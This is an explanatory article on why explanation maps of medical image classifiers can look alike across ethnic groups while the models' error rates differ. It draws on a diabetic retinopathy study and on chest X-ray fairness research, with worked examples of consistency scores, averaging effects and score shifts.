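# When AI explanations look the same across demographic groups but the decisions do not

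## What does it mean for explanations to match and decisions to differ?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure whether an AI system's outcomes are equitable across demographic groups, such as women and men or people of different ethnicities. Researchers in explainable AI build methods that show what a system's output is based on, for example with a heatmap over an X-ray, a list of the facts that raised or lowered a loan applicant's score, or a paragraph of reasons. Popoola and Sheppard surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) and found that the two fields developed largely separately. An explanation audit combines them by checking a model's fairness through its explanations instead of its errors. If the explanations for two groups are alike, the auditor concludes that the system treats both groups alike. This conclusion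 can be wrong because the explanations can show the same evidence for everyone while the system misses more of the sick people in one group than in another.

### From image to decision

A clinic might screen for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, by photographing the back of each patient's eye and running the photograph through a convolutional neural network, an image classifier trained on many photographs labeled with diagnoses. The network's scanning layers look for patterns in the photograph, starting with simple ones such as edges and moving on to more complex ones. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids of numbers, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the photograph. Engineers call these grids feature maps, but we will call them feature grids to distinguish them from the heatmaps that explain a decision.

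In a common design, the network averages each grid down to one number, multiplies that number by a weight from its training, and adds up the products:

score = Σₖ wₖ × average(Fₖ)

Here Fₖ is the k-th feature grid and wₖ is its weight. Suppose there are only two grids, one with an average of 0.5 and a weight of 3, and the other with an average of 0.2 and a weight of −1. The score is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.79.

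To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the model flags the case. A common choice is 50%, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on testing medical devices. With a 50% threshold, the clinic refers this patient to a specialist, but with an 80% threshold it sends the patient home, even though the photograph, the network and the evidence are the same. A system with a shared threshold applies one cut-off to every group.

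### Counting the errors

The table below gives invented results for a model with a shared threshold, in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 100 |
| of whom the model flags | 80 | 60 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 900 |
| of whom the model flags | 45 | 45 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Medical papers often report specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate. The model has a performance gap, meaning a difference between groups in how often it is right or wrong. The gap is entirely among sick people, 40 of whom get no referral in Group 2, compared with 20 in Group 1. Little of this gap shows in overall accuracy,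 which is 93.5% in Group 1 and 91.5% in Group 2, because healthy people outnumber sick people nine to one.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned this kind of comparison into a fairness criterion, equalized odds. Write D = 1 when the model flags a person, Y = 1 when the person has the condition, and G for the group. The criterion is

P(D = 1 | G = 1, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = 2, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

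When y = 1, this requires equal sensitivity, and when y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates. The invented model has equal false positive rates but unequal sensitivity. Other criteria exist, and they can conflict. Demographic parity, for instance, requires only that the model flag the same share of each group. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case in which a model satisfies demographic parity for men and women but classifies 60% of the men and 30% of the women correctly.

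Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, because the model flags more ill people and more healthy ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. If three ill patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.1, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that orders people at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it measures how well a model ranks people, but not how many ill people it will catch at a particular threshold.

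All these measures are "oblivious", Hardt and his co-authors' term for measures that depend only on the model's outputs, the true outcomes and the group labels. Two models can therefore get the same results on every measure while reaching their decisions in entirely different ways. Explanations are meant to show how each model reached its decisions.

### Three kinds of explanation

For images, the usual explanation is an attribution map ("map" for short), a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed to the model's output, according to a given method. The best-known method is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which works in five steps.

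1. Choose a class, such as "retinopathy", and take the network's score for it before the conversion to a probability.
2. For every cell of every feature grid in the last scanning layer, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each grid. The average is the grid's weight.
4. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together, cell by cell.
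5. Set negative cells to zero, so that only places that push the score up remain.

The last scanning layer is the natural choice because its grids respond to complex patterns and still preserve their position in the picture. The resulting map is coarse, however. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used as examples, it had 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the full image. For the simple design described above, the weights from step 3 match the network's own weights up to a constant factor, and the method reduces to an older one, class activation mapping. In that design, the average of the weighted sum of grids, before step 5 removes the negatives, also exactly equals the score, apart from any constant term.

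Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradients with a direct test of each feature grid. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, uses it as a mask, and runs the masked image through the network. The higher the class score for the masked image, the more weight the grid gets in the final map.

When a model scores a person from a list of facts, the standard explanation gives each fact a contribution, the amount it adds to or subtracts from the score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) sets out one such method, SHAP. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output when it has no facts about the person. It then splits the gap between that average and the person's actual output across the facts, so the contributions always add up to the gap. If a lender's model averages 0.50 and gives one applicant 0.60, SHAP might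 assign +0.20 to income and −0.10 to debt.

The credit a fact gets can depend on which other facts are already known. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the score only for applicants with both a steady job and savings, and treats a missing fact as a "no". If an applicant has both and the job is revealed first, the job adds nothing and the savings add 0.4; in the other order, the job adds 0.4 and the savings add nothing. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each fact gets 0.2. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature i simplifies to wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and xᵢ is its value. Income therefore contributes zero for an applicant with exactly average income, however heavily the model weights it.

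Some language models write a justification to go with an answer, and some write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They generate this text by the same kind of process as any other text. SHAP's contributions must add up to the model's output, but no such formula ties a written explanation to the computation behind the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) discusses an early version of this problem, in which a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce convincing reasons that may not be the model's.

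### Three properties that go by the name of stability

People who call an explanation "stable" may mean any of several things. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the field's mathematical definitions and found that the same property is called robustness, stability and even fidelity. Three properties need to be distinguished.

Explanation consistency is how similar explanations are across demographic groups. To measure it, an analyst might average the explanation maps for all the women in a test set, do the same for all the men, and compare the two averages.

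Robustness concerns one person at a time. If a tiny change to the input barely alters the model's output, the explanation should barely change either. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) measures this by the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, within a small neighborhood of that input. Several popular methods did badly. In one case, a network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph of a dog and 0.7307 for a nearly indistinguishable copy, but the explanation maps for the two images were strikingly different. A more recent definition, in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), includes the condition on outputs in the test by counting two inputs as similar only if the model's scores for them are also close.

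Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a person. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, points out that an explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a map that highlights a scanner artifact may accurately reflect what a bad model computes, while one that highlights the tumor may look right but reflect little of what the model did. A radiologist cannot tell the second kind of map from a faithful one by looking at it.

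Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. One approach removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes, though the result depends on what replaces them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those from another method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that some of these findings may come from the tasks in the experiment more than from the methods. Passing the test does not establish faithfulness either, since a map can respond to the weights and still misreport their effect. Testing written reasons is no easier. *Enhancing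 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models.

None of the three properties implies another. For example, a method that returns the same blob in the middle of every image would produce maps that are perfectly robust and consistent across groups but useless for explaining the model.

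The second case is a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. *ExSum* (2022) uses it to show that robustness can conflict with correctness. If the first question is whether some value exceeds 3, people at 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the model may use entirely different facts. A faithful explanation has to change abruptly between them, so it cannot be robust. It can still be consistent if both demographic groups have the same mix of people on each branch.

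Finally, a lender's model might rely on income for one group and on postal code for another. Faithful explanations must then differ between the groups, but they can still be robust as long as no small change to an applicant's data moves that person from one rule to the other.

### The hope, and the four ways it can turn out

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that one hope for explanation methods is that they might "reveal bias or other unintended effects learned by a model". This hope is reasonable because models pick up shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the condition. The review for radiologists cites models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that relied on the chest drains doctors use to treat it. A map centered on the drain reveals this reliance. Explanations are also convenient because a map requires only the model and the image. To compute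 sensitivity, an auditor must know who is really ill, and a hospital whose patients differ from those in the original tests may not have that information yet.

Inferring from similar explanations that a model treats groups alike requires two assumptions. The first is that the explanations are faithful, meaning they accurately reflect the evidence the model uses. The second is that the same kind of evidence leads to equally accurate decisions in every group. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

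Explanations can match or differ between groups, and so can decisions, which match when the groups have equal error rates. If explanations and decisions both match or both differ, comparing the explanations correctly indicates whether the error rates are equal. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Stanley and colleagues in which both differed. The models in that study predicted a child's sex from a brain scan, and their accuracy and explanation maps differed considerably between White and Black children.

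Explanations can also differ while decisions match. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalizes one applicant more for debt and rewards the other more for income. They call this procedural bias, and it would not show up in a table of outcomes.

In the remaining case, explanations match but decisions differ. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, reported this in retinopathy screening, where a network's explanation maps were similar across five ethnic groups but its sensitivity differed. An auditor who saw only the maps would have found little to object to, even though the network missed a larger share of people with retinopathy in some groups than in others.

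## What did the diabetic retinopathy study find?

In a study published in August 2026, Djoumessi and Berens asked whether a network that makes more mistakes for some ethnic groups also relies on different parts of the photograph for those groups. They used 90,595 photographs of the back of the eye, taken from patients in five ethnic groups. The photographs came from EyePACS, a Californian telemedicine platform that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Graders rate such photographs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (proliferative retinopathy, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow), with 1 meaning mild retinopathy. Djoumessi and Berens counted grade 1 and above as disease, so the network only had to separate healthy eyes from diseased ones.

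The network was a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. Djoumessi and Berens used three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, because results can vary between runs. They then made attribution maps of 16 by 16 cells with two methods from the family that includes Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. They mapped only the photographs the network had classified correctly, averaged the maps within each ethnic group, and measured how similar the averages were.

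| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Explanation consistency, one map method | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Explanation consistency, the other map method | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The network missed 23 of every 100 photographs with retinopathy in one group and 46 of every 100 in another. (The paper's text gives 0.83 as the highest sensitivity, but its table and its stated gap of 23 points both imply 0.77.) The AUROC figures show that the network also ranked patients less well in some groups, which changing the threshold could not fix. Explanation consistency, however, varied by only 0.03 under either method.

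Djoumessi and Berens also compared the groups within each grade of disease. Otherwise, the groups' average maps could differ because one group has more severe disease, even if the network treats equally ill patients alike. Consistency remained relatively high. They concluded that performance and explanation consistency capture complementary aspects of a model's behavior, and that fairness evaluations should extend beyond performance.

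The performance gap is the better-supported part of this result, because other researchers have also found gaps in EyePACS data. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) also trained a ResNet-50 on images from the same provider. Its sensitivity for detecting grade 2 and above ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. Both networks were research models, and Koch and colleagues say theirs would need recalibrating before clinical use. But commercial software can also have a gap. In *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, Peeters, Rommes and colleagues (2023) tested a certified product on 16,772 patient visits from EyePACS and found a sensitivity of 84% for White patients and 92% for Latin American patients.

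The claim that the network relied on similar evidence in every group is harder to assess because it depends on how the score works, how averaging affects the maps, and which photographs were compared.

### From two maps to one score

The Explanation Consistency Score (ECS) treats a map as a way of dividing up a fixed amount of credit. Dividing every cell by the map's total makes the cells sum to 1. Call two such maps P and Q, and let M be the map halfway between them, so that mᵢ = ½(pᵢ + qᵢ) in each cell i. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far P and Q lie from M, and the score subtracts it from 1:

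JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

ECS = 1 − JSD(P, Q)

With base-2 logs, identical maps score 1, and maps that share no credited cell score 0.

For example, two maps with four cells each might be P = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The halfway map is (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15). The middle cells are the same in all three maps, so they add nothing. For P, the outer cells give 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.35) = 0.077 and 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.15) = −0.058, which sum to 0.019. For Q, they give −0.067 and 0.083, which sum to 0.016. The divergence is the average of these two sums, about 0.017, so the score is about 0.98.

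Small choices in the code can change this number considerably. The Python library SciPy has a Jensen-Shannon function, but it returns the square root of the divergence and uses natural logs by default. With the square root and base-2 logs, the same two maps score 0.87. With natural logs, they score 0.99 without the root and 0.89 with it. Anyone comparing another model with this study therefore has to check which version the study's code used. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a divergence of 0.10 under the formula above, but to only 0.01 if the code took the root, in which case the group maps would be much more alike than the score suggests. The lowest possible score also depends on the version. With natural logs and no root, two maps with nothing in common would still score 0.31.

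Even in its base-2 form, the score overstates the similarity of maps that share a faint background. Suppose two maps are (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4). Their hottest cells are at opposite ends, so a doctor would say they point to different places. They still score 0.95, because most of the credit in both maps is spread evenly and the score counts that shared background as agreement. The ordinary correlation between them is −0.33, because it first subtracts each map's mean. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares networks' maps with records of where people look, reports both a Jensen-Shannon similarity and a correlation. A study of demographic groups could do the same with almost no extra work.

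The score also compares groups only with each other, so a high value does not show that the maps highlight signs of retinopathy or are faithful for every group.

### What averaging does to the maps

Individual maps in the study look much less alike than the group averages. A single map scored only 0.43 to 0.57 when compared with the average for its own group. This is to be expected, because signs of retinopathy can appear almost anywhere on the retina. One patient may have a hemorrhage above the center of the eye and another a cluster of tiny bulges in the vessels below it. Averaging over many patients blurs these separate spots into a broad haze that can look much the same in every group.

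Averaging can make even a useless method look almost perfectly consistent between any two groups. Suppose a method picked a quarter of the 256 cells at random for each photograph and gave them equal credit, so that its maps had nothing to do with the patient. One of these maps would score about 0.45 against a perfectly even average, which is within the range that the study found for single maps. But the average of 500 such maps would score above 0.99 against the average of another 500.

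The coarse maps add to the problem. In a 16 by 16 map, each cell covers 1/256 of the photograph, an area much larger than the small lesions of early disease. If the network responded to lesions in one group's photographs and to specks of dust beside lesions in another's, the maps could highlight the same cells for both groups.

Alignment matters too, because an average is meaningful only if the same cell shows roughly the same part of the eye in every photograph. Left and right eyes are mirror images, and photographs differ in how much of the retina they show. In their own work on EyePACS images, *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) cropped every photograph to the circle of the retina, masked it to a uniform visible area, and flipped it where necessary so that the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was always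 on the left. Even with the anatomy aligned this way, lesions would not line up across photographs.

A score of 0.90 therefore means little without a baseline, and the natural baseline is the score that two random halves of a single ethnic group would get. If the halves also scored 0.90, patients' ethnicity would make no detectable difference to the average map. If they scored 0.99, then 0.90 between groups would be evidence that the maps differ by ethnicity, and it would be misleading to call them consistent. In the imaginary case above, halves of only 50 maps each would score about 0.98. Real maps are less independent, since a patient can contribute several photographs, so the true baseline could be lower. An analyst can find it by shuffling the ethnicity labels many times and recalculating the score after each shuffle. Without that baseline, the study's scores are compatible with either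 no difference between groups or a modest one.

Using two map methods is a partial safeguard, as both gave fairly high scores. Still, every score from one method was above every score from the other, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of group did. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* reports a sharper version of this problem in chest X-rays. Three networks all had AUROCs above 0.99, but their order from most to least stable reversed when the method changed from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++, two other relatives of Grad-CAM. The paper argues that anyone who claims a model's explanations are stable should either check several kinds of method or limit the claim to one. It discusses stability in general rather than demographic groups, but the same caution applies to a consistency score. Two methods from one family,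 which both build their maps by weighting the network's feature grids, are a weaker check than two that work on different principles.

### The cases without maps

The most serious limitation is that the comparison includes only photographs that the network classified correctly. The sensitivity gap comes entirely from diseased eyes that the network classified as healthy, and the study includes no maps for those eyes. The comparison therefore omits 46% of the diseased photographs in the group with the lowest sensitivity and 23% in the group with the highest.

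This selection makes the maps more likely to agree. The study includes a diseased photograph only if the network detected enough evidence of retinopathy in it, so it compares only correct classifications across groups. The similarity of these maps is evidence against the network relying on, say, vessels in one group and the optic disc in another when it is right, but it does very little to explain why the network is wrong more often for some groups.

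The methods don't require this restriction. Grad-CAM, for example, starts from the score for a chosen class, and an analyst can choose "retinopathy" whether or not the network predicted it. Maps of the missed cases could help distinguish between several explanations. The network might have responded to the right lesion but given it too little weight, it might not have responded to the lesion at all, or the grader might have been wrong and there was no lesion.

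Peeters and colleagues carried out such an examination using the judgment of retina specialists instead of maps. Among White patients who needed a referral, 33.3% of cases showed only hemorrhages, with or without microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels that are often the earliest sign of the disease), compared with 23.5% for all other patients. White patients who needed a referral were therefore more likely to lack other signs that the software could detect, such as fatty deposits or new vessels. The specialists then reviewed all the White patients whom the software had missed and found dust spots and shadows that the original graders had labeled as hemorrhages. In those cases, the software may have been right and the label wrong.

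Either finding could also be true of Djoumessi and Berens's network, and their maps could not reveal it. If one group tends to have fainter lesions, the maps for the cases the network detects may still highlight the same places as in other groups.

Adding the missed cases to the averages would not solve the problem. Suppose that in two groups, one set of cells got all the credit in every case the network caught, and a completely different set got all the credit in every case it missed. With sensitivities of 0.77 and 0.54, the average over all diseased eyes would put 77% of the credit on the first set of cells in one group and 54% in the other. The two averages would still score 0.96. An auditor would have to compare the missed cases separately, both between groups and with the cases the network caught.

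### Correlations from five groups

Djoumessi and Berens also tested whether consistency was associated with the differences in performance. If it were, an auditor without the true diagnoses might be able to use the maps as a warning sign. They found correlations of −0.80 and −0.60, but neither was statistically significant.

With only five groups, this test was very unlikely to find a significant correlation. Each group supplies one point, and an ordinary correlation across five points must be beyond about ±0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. A rank correlation must be perfect. The 95% interval around a correlation of −0.80 runs roughly from −0.99 to +0.28, so the data are compatible with both an almost perfect negative relationship and a weak positive one. Training the network with more seeds makes each point more precise but does not add any groups.

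A correlation of −0.80 would be strong if it were real, so the study does not establish that consistency and performance are unrelated. It does establish, independently of the correlations, that a 23-point gap in sensitivity can exist alongside consistency scores of 0.85 or more, calculated as described above. An auditor who had set 0.85 as the passing score in advance would have passed this network.

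### How much the mix of disease explains

Some of the sensitivity gap may come from differences in the severity of the patients' disease rather than from the network. Mild retinopathy is hard to see, so a network will usually have lower sensitivity in a group with a larger share of mild cases, even if it detects each grade equally well in every group. Koch and colleagues' network assigned the right grade to 63% of the photographs with moderate disease, but to only 12% of those with mild disease.

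Djoumessi and Berens list the number of photographs in each grade for each group. Mild cases make up 31% of the diseased photographs for patients of Indian origin and between 46% and 50% for the other four groups. (The paper does not report these shares, which are calculated from its counts.) All else being equal, the smaller share of mild cases should give the network a higher sensitivity for patients of Indian origin.

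The same shares put a limit on how much of the gap this can explain. If the network detects a fraction a of mild cases and a fraction b of more severe ones, the same in every group, then a group with a mild share of s has

sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × b

and the difference between a group with a 50% share and one with a 31% share is 0.19 × (b − a). Even if the network caught every severe case and missed every mild one, the difference would be 19 points, which is less than the observed 23. With more plausible values, such as 80% for the more severe cases and 40% for the mild ones, it would be about 8 points. Among the other four groups, whose mild shares lie within 4 points of each other, this factor could account for at most 4 points.

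The calculation assumes that the test photographs have the same mix of grades as the published counts. It also treats grades 2 to 4 as equally easy to detect, so a group with more cases in the highest grades could have a further advantage. And it ignores which signs led to each grade, although the findings of Peeters and colleagues suggest that these can differ between groups. The share of mild disease is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it.

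Koch and colleagues' results support this conclusion more directly, because their definition of disease leaves out the mild cases altogether. Sensitivity was still 0.54 for White patients and 0.79 for Indian patients, a gap of 25 points. (The lowest figure, 0.50, was for Native American patients, but that group had only 261 test photographs, including those of healthy eyes.)

Cameras are another possible cause. EyePACS photographs come from many clinics, and Müller and colleagues sorted the cameras into 14 classes. They warn that if a hospital treats mostly one ethnic group and its camera gives photographs a particular hue, a network can learn to associate the hue with the group. An effect of the camera could then be mistaken for a difference between ethnicities. Peeters and colleagues found only a small camera effect in their product. Its AUROC was 0.94 for one camera and between 0.96 and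 0.98 for the others. But the product adjusts the contrast of each photograph before analyzing it, so the result may not apply to other networks.

Koch and colleagues also reported a specificity of 0.99 for White patients and 0.96 for Indian patients, so the network wrongly flagged about 1% of the White patients' photographs without referable disease and about 4% of the Indian patients'. The network both caught more disease and raised more false alarms among Indian patients, as would happen if its scores were generally higher for them and both groups faced the same threshold.

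## How can the decisions differ when the maps match?

An attribution map shows where in the image the evidence is, but not how much evidence there is or how much it takes for the network to flag a case. Two people with identical maps can therefore get different decisions.

### What a map leaves out

Suppose a network scores a photograph by adding up the contributions of three regions. One patient's contributions are (2, 1, 1), for a score of 4, and another's are (4, 2, 2), for a score of 8. If the threshold for referral to a specialist is 5, the network flags only the second patient. But Djoumessi and Berens divided every map by its total before they compared ethnic groups, which would turn both patients' maps into (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The two maps would get a perfect consistency score of 1, even though the decisions differ.

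Dividing by the total stops a few patients with very high scores from dominating a group's average map, but it also removes information about how strong the evidence was. A doctor who inspects maps by eye loses the same information when software rescales each heatmap so that its strongest cell is always bright red.

Grad-CAM and similar methods also discard evidence against the condition, because they set negative cells to zero. A patient with contributions of (2, 1, 1, 0) and one with (2, 1, 1, −3) get the same map, but their scores are 4 and 1. A network might have learned to lower its score whenever some feature of the photograph indicated a particular ethnic group. That feature would be blank on the map, and an auditor would see only lesions highlighted in the usual places.

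An auditor could also keep the totals and compare them between groups. In the simplest network design, though, the total before the software removes the negatives is the score in another form, so the auditor would be comparing scores, which the network already outputs. The totals also wouldn't show the threshold, which no version of the map contains.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

The same thing can happen to whole groups. In the invented example below, N(m, 1) is a bell curve of scores with an average of m and a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores average half a point higher than Group A's, among both healthy and ill people.

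| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of healthy people | N(0, 1) | N(0.5, 1) |
| Scores of ill people | N(2, 1) | N(2.5, 1) |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 1.5 | 69% | 84% |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 1.5 | 7% | 16% |

The AUROC here depends only on the distance between the ill and healthy averages. For a random ill person and a random healthy person from the same group, the ill person's score minus the healthy person's has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The ill person therefore scores higher with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, which is the AUROC, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Adding half a point to everyone's score in a group does not change the AUROC.

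It does change who passes a fixed threshold. A threshold of 1.5 is half a standard deviation below the average score of ill people in Group A, but a full standard deviation below that average in Group B. If each group had 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, the model would miss 31 ill people in Group A and 16 in Group B. It would also raise 60 false alarms in Group A and 143 in Group B. Which group is worse off depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm.

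The maps may not show the extra half point. If it comes from the same places in the same proportions, the normalised maps do not change. If it comes equally from everywhere, perhaps because a camera gives the photographs a certain hue, they change very little. For example, spreading half a point evenly over the three regions of the (2, 1, 1) patient produces a map that still scores above 0.999 against the original.

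### Score shifts in chest X-rays

A model can rank one group's patients slightly more accurately and still detect a smaller share of those who are sick. For *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues trained networks on two public collections of chest X-rays and set one threshold for everyone to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. In one collection, MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was 0.91 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. Yet sensitivity was 79% for Black patients and 84% for White patients, and the false positive rates were 15% and 22%. Scores tended to be lower for Black patients, whether or not they had the condition.

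The networks also predicted a "no finding" label, meaning a clear X-ray. A false positive on this label means the network called a sick person healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, call this underdiagnosis and note that it leaves patients without treatment when they most need it. In the MIMIC-CXR results, the underdiagnosis rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients, although the AUROC was 0.85 for both.

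Some of these shifts came from the makeup of the test sets. Black patients in both collections are younger on average, and the network's outputs placed younger patients closer to "no finding". Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to give the racial groups equal numbers, similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. The underdiagnosis rate for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR then fell to 21%, against 20% for White patients, so age and prevalence explain most of that gap. They explain little of the shift for pleural effusion, which hardly changed, with sensitivities of 80% and 85% after resampling.

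A much larger comparison suggests that such shifts are common. *FRAME* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026; published in August and revised under a different title in November) uses chest X-rays from six sources. Two sources, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and Stanford Hospital in California, record patients' race. The main comparison covers 117 models, each using features from an existing image network to detect one finding, such as a fracture. No model had a significant race difference in AUROC within either hospital. But the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 false positives per 100 images without the finding.

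If scores follow bell curves like those in the table, shifting a group's scores by only 0.37 standard deviations can raise its false positive rate from 20% to 32%.

The team used another 299 models to study pretraining, the general training a network receives before it is fitted to a particular finding. For most of these models, they pretrained the network themselves and varied the training objective, the racial mix of the images or the wording of the accompanying radiology reports. Across 364 pairs of models, the race difference in AUROC never changed significantly. The race difference in the false positive rate changed significantly in 19 to 30 of every 52 pairs with different objectives when the training data had its natural racial mix. Balancing the data by race changed it in 15 of 78 pairs, increasing it in 7 and reducing it in 8.

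### The difference expected by chance

These results depend on a correction for chance. Researchers often report the gap between the highest and lowest group rates, which can never be negative, so even a fair model will appear to have one. Suppose the true rate of false positives is 20% in each of five groups. With 100 healthy people per group, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the gap would average about 9 points. With 10,000 per group, it would average about 1 point.

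In the August version, Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the difference expected by chance from the number of images in each group, by simulating groups with the same true performance. This treated every image as independent, but many patients have several X-rays. In November, they resampled patients instead, keeping each person's images together, to measure how much the results vary from one set of patients to another. This raised the estimate by a median factor of 1.15 for AUROC and 2.14 for the false positive rate. The differences in false positive rates were significant even against the higher estimate.

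The revision also corrected a more serious problem. The August version reported race differences in AUROC beyond chance in 79 of 130 cases. But it pooled all six sources and put everyone from the four sources without race records into a group called "Other", so it was partly comparing hospitals. The November comparisons leave this group out.

Studies by other teams show a similar contrast. Lotfinia and colleagues found that nine of 22 published studies reported enough detail to check. Only one of 34 differences in AUROC between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in sensitivity or the false positive rate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, for example, found underdiagnosis rates that differed by 12.2 points between groups defined by race and sex, where chance would produce a difference of about 1.7 points.

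The lack of significant AUROC differences does not prove that the models rank every group equally well. AUROC estimates depend on the number of ill patients, who may be few in a small group, while false positive rates usually rest on far more images, so the test could miss a modest difference in ranking. The study also made no attribution maps, so its connection to explanations is an inference. It shows that error rates often differ without a detectable difference in ranking, and because of how maps are normalised, they could be alike despite the different error rates. Nobody has checked whether the maps of these models are alike.

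### When the ranking differs too

A shared threshold cannot be the whole cause of the gap in the retinopathy study, because AUROC itself ranged from 0.83 to 0.92. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that range. The formula from the August version of Lotfinia and colleagues' study gives an expected difference of only about 0.04 for groups of this size. (This calculation assumes that the test set contained 15% of each group's published images, in line with the study's design.)

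A shift in scores changes sensitivity and the false positive rate together. But in four of the five ethnic groups, specificity was 0.97 (a false positive rate of 0.03), while sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.68. The network classified healthy eyes about equally well in these groups but missed a larger share of diseased eyes in some of them. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that the cause may be differences in how the disease appears, in the images or in the groups' data.

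Fainter disease in the same place would produce this pattern. If the average score of ill people in Group A of the table fell from 2 to 1.35 and the average for healthy people stayed at 0, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.83. At a threshold of 1.5, sensitivity would fall from 69% to 44%, while the false positive rate would stay at 7%. The normalised maps of the ill patients could still match those of other groups.

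Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, call this kind of difference a presentation disparity, meaning that the same condition looks different across groups. The cause can be biological, as when breast density affects how a tumor appears in men and women, or it can lie in the health system. For example, if doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, the disease will look more advanced in that region's scans. Jones and colleagues stress that a disease may therefore not be equally predictable in every group, so a performance gap alone does not show that the model is at fault.

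Poor images can hide lesions in much the same way. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) reports that a network grading retinopathy in EyePACS photographs was less accurate on poorer images, and that its accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 across ethnic groups. Image quality can also vary with ethnicity. *Retinograd-AI*, a study of another kind of retinal image used for inherited eye disease, reports that 67.7% of images from Asian and mixed-ethnicity patients were good enough to grade, compared with 80.2% for White patients. Quality probably matters less in the study by Djoumessi and Berens, who kept only photographs that had passed a quality check, though those photographs may still differ in clarity.

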